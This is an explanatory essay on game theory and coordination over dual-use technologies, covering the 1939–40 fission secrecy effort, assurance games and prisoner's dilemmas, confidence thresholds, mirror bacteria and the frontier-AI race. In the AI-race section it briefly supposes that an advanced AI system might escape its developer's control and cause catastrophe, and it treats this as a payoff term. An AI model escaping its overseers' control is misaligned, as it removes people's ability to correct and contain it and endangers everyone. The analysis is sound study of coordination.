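# Common knowledge and mutual assurance in coordination on dual-use technologies

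## Why actors who share a principle may all break it

Dual-use technology means knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Scientists, companies and states working with it often agree that some step is too dangerous, then take it anyway because each doubts that the others will hold back. Common knowledge and mutual assurance are relevant to this problem. Both ideas are connected with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Mutual assurance is each party's justified confidence, whatever its basis, that the others will hold back. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

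In an early and well-documented case, a small group of physicists tried in 1939 and 1940 to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals.

### The fission secrecy effort of 1939–40

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee from the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear energy for over five years. If each split released more than one new neutron, the process could sustain itself in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

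On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose Paris laboratory was one of the few able to make the decisive measurement. He mentioned the danger of bombs, explained that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publication, and promised to cable if they reached a decision. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission but did not bring up secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

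The Columbia physicists had by then found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to abide by the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors keep sending papers to the journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript. Eugene Wigner, another of the group, wrote to Paul Dirac in England that American scientists were willing to cooperate but saw that they might lose out if they acted alone.

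Agreement spread quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support from Britain. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the agreement too. Niels Bohr doubted that fission would yield a bomb and that anyone could keep the secret, but he went along.

In Paris, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski declined. They cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron emission, and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he would publish. Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April *Nature* printed a second Paris paper, which estimated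 that each fission released between three and four neutrons. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the first official German interest to that paper. Two days after it appeared, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive, and on 29 April a conference under the education ministry decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany.

Weart gives several reasons why the Paris group published, drawn largely from what its members later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The group thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power for industry much closer, and feared for its funding if others published first. Its members found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, so far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics.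 Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the scheme more plausible. The group also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if every laboratory kept its word.

In a letter to Szilard of 19 April, Joliot gave a narrower explanation. He wrote that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it extended to every laboratory able to take up the question. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history of the bomb project, gives a third, that the refusal was apparently due to a single letter in the *Physical Review* sent in before all the Americans had joined. Weart and Smyth disagree about which American publication led to the refusal, but both describe a group that saw American work in print while Americans were asking it not to publish.

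The second attempt succeeded. Once war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on much as before. In the spring of 1940 (Smyth says April, Weart about the beginning of June) Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, should control such papers. Breit told Weart in a 1975 interview that some of those present were sceptical. He then wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before publication so that a subcommittee could decide by post which ones to hold back. Sensitive papers would go only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates so that authors would get credit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled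 American publication on fission. Smyth called the arrangement purely voluntary and "very successful in preventing publication".

Physicists' preferences had changed since 1939 and the procedure for withholding papers had improved, and it is hard to separate the two effects. France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Under the new procedure, an author who held back a paper no longer had to trust each American rival separately, since the rivals' papers had to pass the same subcommittee, and the European rivals had already gone silent.

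### What makes a technology dual-use

Fission was clearly dual-use, because the same chain reaction can drive a power station or a bomb. The Paris group was interested in the power station. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) distinguishes four definitions of the term. The one in European Union export law covers items with both civil and military uses, while a broader one covers anything that people can use for good or bad purposes. The broader definition is more useful for questions of restraint, because civilian products can also do grave harm. But it should be limited to serious harm, since it would otherwise include every kitchen knife. Hähnel's example from artificial intelligence is a pattern-recognition algorithm that can identify military targets or, after adaptation, cancer cells.

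In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to look for a way to make an influenza virus spread through the air between people. He supposes a 50 per cent chance that the knowledge leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to an attack that kills 100,000. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so on these invented numbers she should not pursue the project.

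Douglas simplifies the case by assuming that nobody else will make the discovery if she does not. He points out that in practice somebody else might. Her restraint then adds less safety than the calculation implies, and how much less depends on other people, who may be making the same calculation about her.

### The choice as a game

In a simple example, the directors of two laboratories, A and B, have each concluded that a certain result is too dangerous to publish. Each can restrain, by keeping to this shared principle, or proceed, by publishing anyway. They choose separately, without seeing each other's choice. The table shows their payoffs for each outcome, with A's listed first.

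| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs include everything the directors care about, conscience as well as prestige and money. Both directors value joint restraint most, at 4. A director who proceeds while the other restrains gets the credit for the discovery, but she has also helped to release something she thinks is dangerous, so she values the result at 3. If both proceed, they share the credit for releasing it, and each values the result at 2. A director who restrains alone gets 0, because the other laboratory releases it anyway and hers has fallen behind.

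An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Joint restraint and joint proceeding are both equilibria. A director who switched from joint restraint to proceeding would drop from 4 to 3, and one who switched from joint proceeding to restraint would drop from 2 to 0. The two mixed outcomes are unstable because either director could gain by switching alone. The one restraining would rise from 0 to 2, and the one proceeding would rise from 3 to 4.

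So the directors can end up with 2 points each even though both believe in the principle and would prefer 4. Suppose A's director is certain that B will publish. Her restraint would not prevent the harm, and it would leave her 2 points worse off. She therefore publishes too, which does not show that she never believed in the principle. Her confidence threshold is the probability of B's restraint at which restraint becomes her best choice. It lies somewhere between certainty that B will publish and full trust in B.

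Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The second name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to leave and chase a hare.

The problem changes if a laboratory that publishes alone wins a very large grant, so that proceeding while the other restrains is worth 5 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same.

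| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A proceeds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by proceeding whether B restrains (5 against 4) or proceeds (2 against 0). The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to proceed and get 2 each, even though both would prefer joint restraint, which gives them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a director who is sure of the other's restraint gains by proceeding.

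### Three reasons for breaking a principle

An actor may fail to act on a principle because it never sincerely held it. Such an actor might value joint restraint at only 1, less than the 2 it gets when everyone proceeds, and may endorse the principle in the hope that its rivals will obey it. Another actor may sincerely prefer a world in which everyone holds back, yet gain by proceeding whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A third may be sincere and willing to hold back if the others do, but doubt that they will.

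Assurance directly removes only the doubt about whether others will hold back. An insincere actor who learns that its rivals will hold back still proceeds, with less competition, and an actor in the prisoner's dilemma who learns the same thing can get the payoff of 5 by proceeding. Those cases require changing what the actors want or what they get from proceeding. For instance, a penalty of more than 1 for proceeding alone would reduce that payoff from 5 to below the 4 for mutual restraint, turning the second table back into an assurance game.

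From outside, these actors all look alike because each endorses restraint and then proceeds. They are hard to tell apart even in the 1939 case, for which historians have the letters. Joliot's dislike of secrecy suggests that he never fully shared the principle. His letter of 19 April suggests that he did, although he had just refused a colleague's request and had reason to be gracious. The fear of losing funds shows that publishing first had its own rewards, perhaps large enough to make this a prisoner's dilemma. There was also doubt that every laboratory would keep the pact. The expectation that papers would leak to Germany made joint restraint itself less valuable, and no promise from Columbia could have changed that. Doubt about the other laboratories was probably a large part of the refusal, but the evidence does not show that removing it would have been enough.

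Szilard did not rely on trust alone. After the first Paris paper, he argued to Fermi that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to withhold his too, because he would be at a disadvantage if Columbia could read his work and he could not read theirs. Fermi did not accept this argument.

### Knowing, and knowing that the other knows

Even when doubt is the only obstacle, it may not be enough for each side to learn what the other thinks. Suppose that Rosa directs laboratory A and Karl directs laboratory B, with the payoffs in the first table. A journal editor privately tells Rosa that Karl wants to exercise restraint as long as she does too. He then privately tells Karl the same about Rosa. Both now know that both favour restraint. This is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others know it.

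Rosa doesn't know that the editor has spoken to Karl. For all she knows, Karl still expects her to publish, in which case he will publish too, and she had better do the same. Karl can reason in the same way about her. If the editor then tells Rosa that Karl knows her view, she still can't be sure Karl knows that she knows his. If he doesn't, he may expect her to publish out of caution, and publish himself.

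The editor could instead say it once to Rosa and Karl together. Rosa hears it, sees Karl hear it, sees him notice that she has heard, and so on, so the fact becomes common knowledge. How much of this endless chain people need is a question for the formal theory. Both could still proceed, since joint proceeding remains an equilibrium, but neither could justify it by supposing that the other doesn't know of her or his willingness.

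Szilard's circle worked mostly by private letter, cable and word of mouth. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who made the final decision to release the papers, did not know how many others had already agreed, according to Weart, and Bohr apparently did not post his instructions to Copenhagen immediately. The American scheme of 1940 centred on journal editors, and the censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all scientific publications in the United States.

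## Working out whether the actors face an assurance game

Assurance can help only if the actor would hold back once it was certain that all the others would. In the running example, a director in the assurance game would hold back, but one who could win the large grant by publishing alone would still publish.

If the answer is no, anything that gives the actor good reason to be confident can help. If the answer is yes, the remedy has to change the payoffs, for example through a penalty, the loss of the grant, inspections that make cheating less profitable, or new evidence about the harm.

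If an actor would proceed even when sure that others would restrain, the next question is whether it would rather see everyone restrain than everyone proceed. An actor with that preference is in a prisoner's dilemma, and may support a binding rule that applies to itself as well as to its rivals. An actor without it never shared the principle, and will probably oppose such a rule or try to weaken it.

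### Evidence beyond what actors say

An actor's claim that it would hold back if its rivals did is weak evidence, because an actor in a prisoner's dilemma benefits when its rivals hold back and so has good reason to make the same claim. An investigator would do better to start by estimating what the actor would gain by going ahead alone, in sales, grants, prestige or military advantage, and what it would keep if everyone held back.

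Past conduct helps only if the investigator knows what the actor expected of the others at the time. An actor who doubts that the others will hold back may go ahead in either game, so Joliot's decision to publish in 1939 is weak evidence of which one he faced. Episodes in which the actor had good reason to expect restraint are more useful. American physicists were in roughly that position from mid-1940, and they withheld their fission papers, although they had few places to publish anyway because journal editors were cooperating with Breit's subcommittee.

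Budget requests, planning papers and private letters can show why an actor is in a hurry. Fear of what a rival will do if it gets the technology first is consistent with an assurance game, while plans that depend on profits from being the only one to have it point to a prisoner's dilemma. These documents also need to be read carefully, because people often write them to win arguments inside an organisation, and a company's directors, investors and researchers may want different things.

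### Five factors and the payoffs behind them

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. By cooperating they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in making systems safe, secure and socially beneficial, which corresponds to restraint here. If p is the probability that the other side restrains, restraint is the better choice when

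p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the payoff from joint restraint, b from restraining alone, c from proceeding alone and d from joint proceeding. In the assurance version of the running example these are 4, 0, 3 and 2. A director who thinks her rival equally likely to restrain or publish expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from publishing, so she publishes. The table shows a change in each factor that would be large enough to reverse her decision, with everything else staying the same.

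| Factor | Quantity | Change | Restraint against publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p | 0.5 to 0.9 | 3.6 against 2.9 |
| Shared upside | a | 4 to 5.5 | 2.75 against 2.5 |
| Low exposure | b | 0 to 1.5 | 2.75 against 2.5 |
| Low advantage | c | 3 to 1.5 | 2 against 1.75 |
| Shared downside | d | 2 to 0.5 | 2 against 1.75 |

The 1939 proposal to send papers to journals but delay printing would have lowered the exposure of a laboratory that held back alone, because it could still have proved that it was first. Regulation and liability reduce the advantage of going ahead alone. Askell and colleagues think such pressures best explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they too profit from reaching the market early. Many changes affect several payoffs at once. For example, evidence that a result is more dangerous than the directors thought lowers the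 value of every outcome in which somebody publishes, including the one in which a director holds back alone.

The answer to the diagnostic question depends only on whether a exceeds c, because the other two payoffs drop out of the condition when p is 1. In the version with the grant, compensating a director for being left behind would not be enough to make joint restraint stable, since she would still prefer 5 to 4. Askell and colleagues observe more generally that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

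Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If A learns that B now gains more from joint restraint, A has more reason to expect restraint from B and is more likely to show restraint too. Distrust can build up in the same way. Askell and colleagues add that their two-choice model is a simplification, because investment in safety comes in degrees and a company may neglect it without deciding to. An investigator who treats every lapse as a deliberate choice will mistake other situations for prisoner's dilemmas.

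### When only one side needs reassurance

Sometimes one actor would show restraint regardless of what the other did. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-sided assurance game between two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose whether to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C and would like Row to join in. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. The table lists Row's payoff first.

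| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better by choosing C, whether Row chooses C (1 rather than 0) or D (0.5 rather than 0). If Row knows this, Row also chooses C, and both get 1. If Row thinks Column may well choose D, Row may choose D while Column chooses C, which gives Row 0 and Column 0.5.

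The running example becomes one-sided if Karl, the director of laboratory B, cares so much about having no part in a dangerous release that restraining while Rosa publishes is worth 3 to him instead of 0. He then does better by restraining whether Rosa restrains (4 against 3) or publishes (3 against 2). Rosa's payoffs are unchanged, so she restrains if she knows this about Karl, but may publish if she mistakes him for an ordinary rival.

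Rosa has to learn what Karl wants, but Karl doesn't need to know anything about her. The ordinary stag hunt is harder. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players who understand each other's payoffs perfectly can still fail to coordinate, because the game has more than one equilibrium and they need a way to settle on the better one.

### How group size changes the answer

With many actors, each one's choice may make little difference to the result. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model this with a population of 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1. Those who follow an ethical norm give up a share c of it, and those who ignore the norm give up nothing. If too few members of a group comply, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r. Strategies spread by imitation. Researchers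 compare payoffs with one another and are more likely to copy someone who is doing better.

Suppose that complying lowers a researcher's utility by 0.1, that the expected loss from failure (r × m) is 0.5, and that at least half the group must comply. In a group of five, her choice makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four comply. If each of them is equally likely to comply or not, the chance of that is 37.5 per cent. Complying then reduces her expected loss by 0.19, which is more than the 0.1 she gives up. In a group of 19, her choice makes a difference only if exactly nine of the other 18 comply. The chance of that is 18.5 per cent and the reduction is 0.09, so she is better off not complying.

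In the simulations, too, cooperation did better when it required less sacrifice, when groups were smaller, and when researchers thought failure was more likely or more damaging. Requiring little sacrifice did not guarantee success. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest aiming agreements at individual laboratories or professional organisations, and starting with a few modest demands. They offer these lessons as hypotheses to test against evidence.

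Whether the actors face an assurance game also depends on how many of them must comply. If four of the group of five are enough for the norm to succeed, a researcher who is certain the other four will comply has a reason to free-ride, because she gets 1 by ignoring the norm and 0.9 by complying. If the norm fails unless all five comply, she gets 0.9 by complying and 0.5 by ignoring it, so the game becomes an assurance game. Yet LaCroix and Mohseni generally found cooperation less likely to succeed when it required a larger fraction of the group.

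The advice about small groups applies only partly to dual-use technology. In the model, a group that fails harms only its own members. But when a single laboratory can release something that harms everybody, dividing the world's laboratories into small groups does not reduce the number that have to restrain themselves.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In one such case, that of mirror bacteria, few laboratories have much to gain by going ahead. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would reverse the handedness of both, and of its other biological molecules.

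In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The group had 38 authors working in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States. They argued that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences in humans, animals and plants, as well as many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of species. They wanted funders to refuse to support any attempt to create mirror bacteria, and they proposed measures to stop anyone producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

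Most laboratories would give up little by not building mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce these molecules without mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on that research. A laboratory that accepts their analysis would also lose by going ahead alone, since it would share the damage. It would have little reason to build a mirror bacterium even if somebody else already had. For such a laboratory, restraint is the better choice whatever the others do, which makes the problem easier than an assurance game.

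Past conduct broadly supports this diagnosis. Creating mirror bacteria once appealed to many researchers. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a February 2019 workshop where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a compelling project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. In the same year, according to Ornes, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab that included the risks of mirror life. Esvelt later signed the 2024 warning, as did researchers whose long-term goal had been to create mirror bacteria. Because those researchers gave up that goal, their statement is better evidence than an endorsement from people who had no such goal to give up.

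*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that no research group was known to be working on mirror organisms, although the EU, the United States and China had funded projects, some as recently as 2019. This is little evidence of how laboratories would behave if tempted, because none could have succeeded yet. Experts cited in the piece expect the technical obstacles to take another 10 to 30 years to overcome.

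Since the warning, attention has turned to research that could make mirror life easier to build. Ireland writes that in late 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other bioscience might inadvertently make mirror life possible. The United Nations' scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. The United Nations University describes the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. WHO (2026) lists mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins among the possible key steps towards mirror life.

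What regulators ban will affect which game each laboratory faces. At a panel covered in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, a GESDA adviser, argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks. A team developing mirror proteins as drugs gives up little if a ban covers only mirror organisms. If the ban also covered the enzymes it works with, the team could lose its whole research programme, while a team working on ordinary cells would lose nothing.

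Scientists also disagree about the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. That does not mean he wants to build them, but a laboratory that shared his view would have less to fear from going ahead, and even limited benefits might then tempt it.

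### The dispute over the AI race

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, may have much more to gain by going ahead alone. One view is that racing is dominant, or a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do. Suppose the first developer to reach some level of capability can use its systems to improve too fast for anyone else to catch up. A developer can then win that lead by continuing if its rivals pause, and if they race, continuing is its only chance of stopping them from winning it.

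Repeated dealings can normally make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version with the grant, an actor that breaks joint restraint gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4). If its rival never restrains again, the actor loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of each further round is more than one in three. A race with a decisive finish could remove those later rounds.

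Whether AI development has such a finish is uncertain. Askell and colleagues (2019) called the case for one speculative and thought that companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They also cited research on other industries in which late entrants often did better than the first company, partly because they could learn from its work. If the same is true of AI, going ahead alone would bring less advantage than the argument for racing requires.

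Doubt about a rival can defeat restraint even in an assurance game. Some people also argue for racing because nobody can reliably check whether a rival has paused, but this does not show that a developer would race if it were certain that the others had paused. An argument from minimising the worst possible regret does not show this either. In the assurance version, a director who restrains while her rival publishes does 2 points worse than she could have done, and one who publishes while her rival restrains does 1 point worse. Publishing therefore minimises her worst regret, even though she most wants joint restraint.

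The main reply to the claim that proceeding is a dominant strategy is that an advanced system might escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe that harms the developer along with everyone else. Suppose that a catastrophe is worth −5 to everyone, and that its probability, q, is the same whether one developer proceeds or both do. In the version with the grant, proceeding alone is then worth 5 × (1 − q) − 5 × q, or 5 − 10q, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint once q exceeds 10 per cent.

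| Outcome for a developer | q = 2 per cent | q = 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It proceeds alone | 4.8 | 2 |
| Both proceed | 1.86 | −0.1 |
| It restrains alone | −0.1 | −1.5 |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma at 2 per cent, but at 30 per cent it is an assurance game. The developer then holds back if it is sure its rival will too, but races if it expects its rival to race, because its own restraint would not prevent the catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and they also depend on a pause making the technology safer or on restraint lasting. If a pause only postpones the same gamble, joint restraint is worth less than 4 and the reply is weaker.

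Developers can disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 30 per cent and B at 2 per cent, B proceeds whatever A does. A would have held back alongside a rival that shared its estimate, but it expects B to proceed, so it races too and gets −0.1 instead of the −1.5 it would get by holding back alone. Reassuring A cannot solve this, because A is right about what B will do. A solution has to change B's estimate of the risk or B's payoffs. Askell and colleagues describe the same danger, that cautious companies have more reason to expect nobody to reciprocate their restraint when less cautious companies underrate the risks.

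Racing may also increase the risk if developers cut safety work to save time. Suppose q is 30 per cent when one developer proceeds and 60 per cent when both do. Each developer then gets −2.2 if both proceed, but −1.5 if it holds back while its rival proceeds, so it does better by holding back even if its rival goes ahead. OpenAI made a commitment along these lines in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

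### Investment already made

An actor's game can change even if its view of the danger does not. In the assurance version of the running example, publishing alone is worth 3 and joint publishing 2. Suppose those figures already subtract 1.5 for specialised equipment that a laboratory must buy to obtain the result. Before buying it, a director who is sure her rival will restrain prefers to restrain too, by 4 to 3. After buying it, she cannot recover the 1.5 whatever she decides, so it no longer counts against publishing. Publishing alone is now worth 4.5 and joint publishing 3.5, while joint restraint is still worth 4 and restraining alone 0. She therefore prefers to publish even if she is sure her rival will restrain.

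If both laboratories have bought the equipment, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would now publish even if it trusted the other completely, although it may have bought the equipment only as insurance, because it did not trust the other.

The warning about mirror bacteria came at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to build them, when few laboratories could have had much equipment useful only for that purpose. By contrast, an AI developer that has already paid for a large training run may no longer stand by what it said about restraint before spending the money. Only spending on things it cannot use for another purpose has this effect. Computers keep much of their value if the developer can run existing products on them or rent them out, but the money spent on a half-finished training run is lost if the developer abandons it.

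## Working out how much confidence each actor needs

An actor in an assurance game holds back once it is sure enough that the others will too. In the assurance version of the running example, let p be the probability that Rosa gives to Karl's restraint. If she restrains, she gets 4 if he does too and 0 if he doesn't, so she expects 4p. If she publishes, she gets 3 if he restrains and 2 if he doesn't. Restraint is at least as good for her when

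4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to 3p ≥ 2. Her confidence threshold is therefore 2/3. At 60 per cent confidence she expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from publishing, so she publishes. At 70 per cent she expects 2.8 and 2.7, so she holds back.

The threshold is above one half because Rosa loses 2 points by wrongly trusting Karl and only 1 by wrongly doubting him. She therefore needs his restraint to be twice as likely as his publishing. With the payoffs a, b, c and d labelled as before, the general formula is

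threshold = (d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c))

Multiplying every payoff by a million does not change the threshold. But the threshold changes a lot when joint restraint is only slightly better than proceeding alone. The table shows this for different values of a, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| Value of joint restraint | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 95 per cent |
| 3.5 | 80 per cent |
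| 4 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 50 per cent |
| 6 | 40 per cent |

If an investigator knows only that an actor values joint restraint at between 3.5 and 5, the confidence that actor needs could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent.

Actors in the same situation can have different thresholds. In the earlier example of two AI developers, where going ahead causes a catastrophe with probability q, the formula gives a threshold of 2(1 − q) / (1 + 8q) when q is above 10 per cent. A developer that puts the risk at 30 per cent needs 41 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back, while one that puts it at 12 per cent needs 90 per cent. If a pledge gave both of them 70 per cent confidence, only the more worried developer would hold back.

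### Risk dominance

A director who has no idea what her rival will do might treat his two choices as equally likely, and she would then publish. Publishing is therefore the risk-dominant choice, which in a symmetric two-player game means the best choice when the other player is equally likely to choose either option. Restraint is risk dominant only when the threshold is below one half.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the concept in a 1988 book, ranked it below the principle that players should choose the equilibrium that is better for everybody, which here is joint restraint. According to *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), Harsanyi and Selten knew that the justification for this ranking was questionable. Van Damme and Carlsson offer a bet as a counterexample. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if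 the stranger declines. Both of you would gain if both accepted, but you should accept only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will too. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

### When every rival has to hold back

With more than two laboratories, a single publication may be enough to release the result. Suppose that Rosa gets 4 only if all her rivals hold back with her, and that publication by any one of them affects her payoffs as Karl's did. She still needs a probability of 2/3, but now that all of them will hold back. If their choices are independent, the probability that all hold back is the product of the separate probabilities.

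| Laboratories, including hers | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67 per cent |
| 3 | 82 per cent |
| 6 | 92 per cent |
| 10 | 96 per cent |

A director who gives each rival a 90 per cent chance of restraint should hold back in a group of four (0.9³ is 0.73) but not in a group of five (0.9⁴ is 0.66). A single doubtful laboratory can also change her decision. If she is certain of four rivals but gives the fifth a 60 per cent chance of restraint, the chance that all five hold back is 60 per cent, and she publishes. This arithmetic makes sense of Joliot's condition in April 1939 that an agreement had to cover every laboratory able to take up the question.

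Assuming that rivals decide independently is pessimistic. If they are all waiting for the same government's decision, they will probably all hold back or all publish. The chance that all of them hold back is then close to the chance that a given one does, so 67 per cent confidence may be enough for a large group.

### Slightly different readings of the danger

So far the directors have known their payoffs exactly. In practice each laboratory makes its own estimate of how dangerous a result is, and small differences between the estimates can decide the outcome. Game theorists study this with global games, in which each player sees the true situation with a small private error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the reasoning with two people deciding whether to invest, and the same steps work for Rosa and Karl.

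Suppose publishing does extra harm, h, that the running example's payoffs left out. Each director's payoff for publishing falls by h, whatever the other does. A negative h means those payoffs overstated the harm. Rosa's expected gain from holding back instead of publishing is now 3p − 2 + h. If h is below −1, she publishes even if she is certain Karl will hold back. If h is above 2, she holds back even if she is certain he will publish. When h is between −1 and 2, joint restraint and joint publication would both be equilibria if both directors knew h exactly.

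Now suppose that each of them estimates h separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neither has any other information about h, but both know how the errors are distributed. Suppose that Rosa's estimate is −0.9. To hold back, she would need to be at least 97 per cent sure that Karl will hold back too. But he will certainly publish if his own estimate is below −1, and there is a 24 per cent chance of that. She can therefore be at most 76 per cent sure that he will hold back, so she publishes.

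The same argument rules out restraint at every estimate below −0.79. Karl can work this out too, so Rosa should not expect him to restrain if his estimate is below that. This rules out restraint for her below −0.63, and repeating the reasoning rules it out below −0.49, and so on upwards. A matching argument starts from estimates above 2, where each director restrains whatever the other does, and works downwards. It rules out publishing above 1.79, then above progressively lower estimates. The two arguments meet at 0.5, so each director publishes below that estimate and restrains above it.

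They meet there because a director whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff believes Karl's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it. He restrains if it is above and publishes if it is below, so she has to treat the two choices as equally likely. At even odds, 3p − 2 + h is zero when h is 0.5. In the running example h is 0, so both directors almost certainly publish. Joint restraint would have to be worth 5 instead of 4 to bring the cutoff down to 0, because half of 5 equals the 2.5 that a director expects from publishing at even odds.

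Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved the general result for games with two players and two choices. As the errors approach zero, this step-by-step reasoning forces the players to make the risk-dominant choice. This is odd because perfect information allows both equilibria, while almost perfect information allows only one. They attribute the difference to the lack of common knowledge, and compare it to the e-mail game, a puzzle about two players who confirm each other's messages. Rosa's estimate may be far from −1, but she has to consider what Karl thinks she thinks, and a long enough chain of such thoughts ends at an estimate where somebody certainly publishes.

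Few laboratory directors reason like this, and Morris and Shin do not suppose that people do. They treat even odds as a shortcut that lets an analyst predict the outcome without following the whole chain of reasoning. For large groups, the shortcut is to assume that the proportion of others who will show restraint is equally likely to be anything from none to all.

The requirement for cooperation becomes much stricter as laboratories are added. Van Damme and Carlsson show that in a group of n players, a player at the cutoff assigns a probability of only 1/n to all the others cooperating. This is because the others all cooperate only if her estimate is the most pessimistic of the n about cooperation, and each player is equally likely to have the most pessimistic estimate. In the running example, joint restraint would have to be worth 7 with three laboratories and 13 with six.

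But this depends on the doubts having a common source. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this version with one in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare. One hunter's temptation is then no evidence about whether another is tempted, and cooperation can survive if the chance is small enough for the size of the group. If each laboratory had an independent 5 per cent chance of some private temptation to publish, Rosa could be 77 per cent sure that all five of her rivals would hold back, which is enough for her to do the same. With nine rivals she could be only 63 per cent sure, and she would publish. They think which version to use depends on the case. Separate estimates of the same danger fit the common-source version, while a funding crisis at one laboratory fits the independent one.

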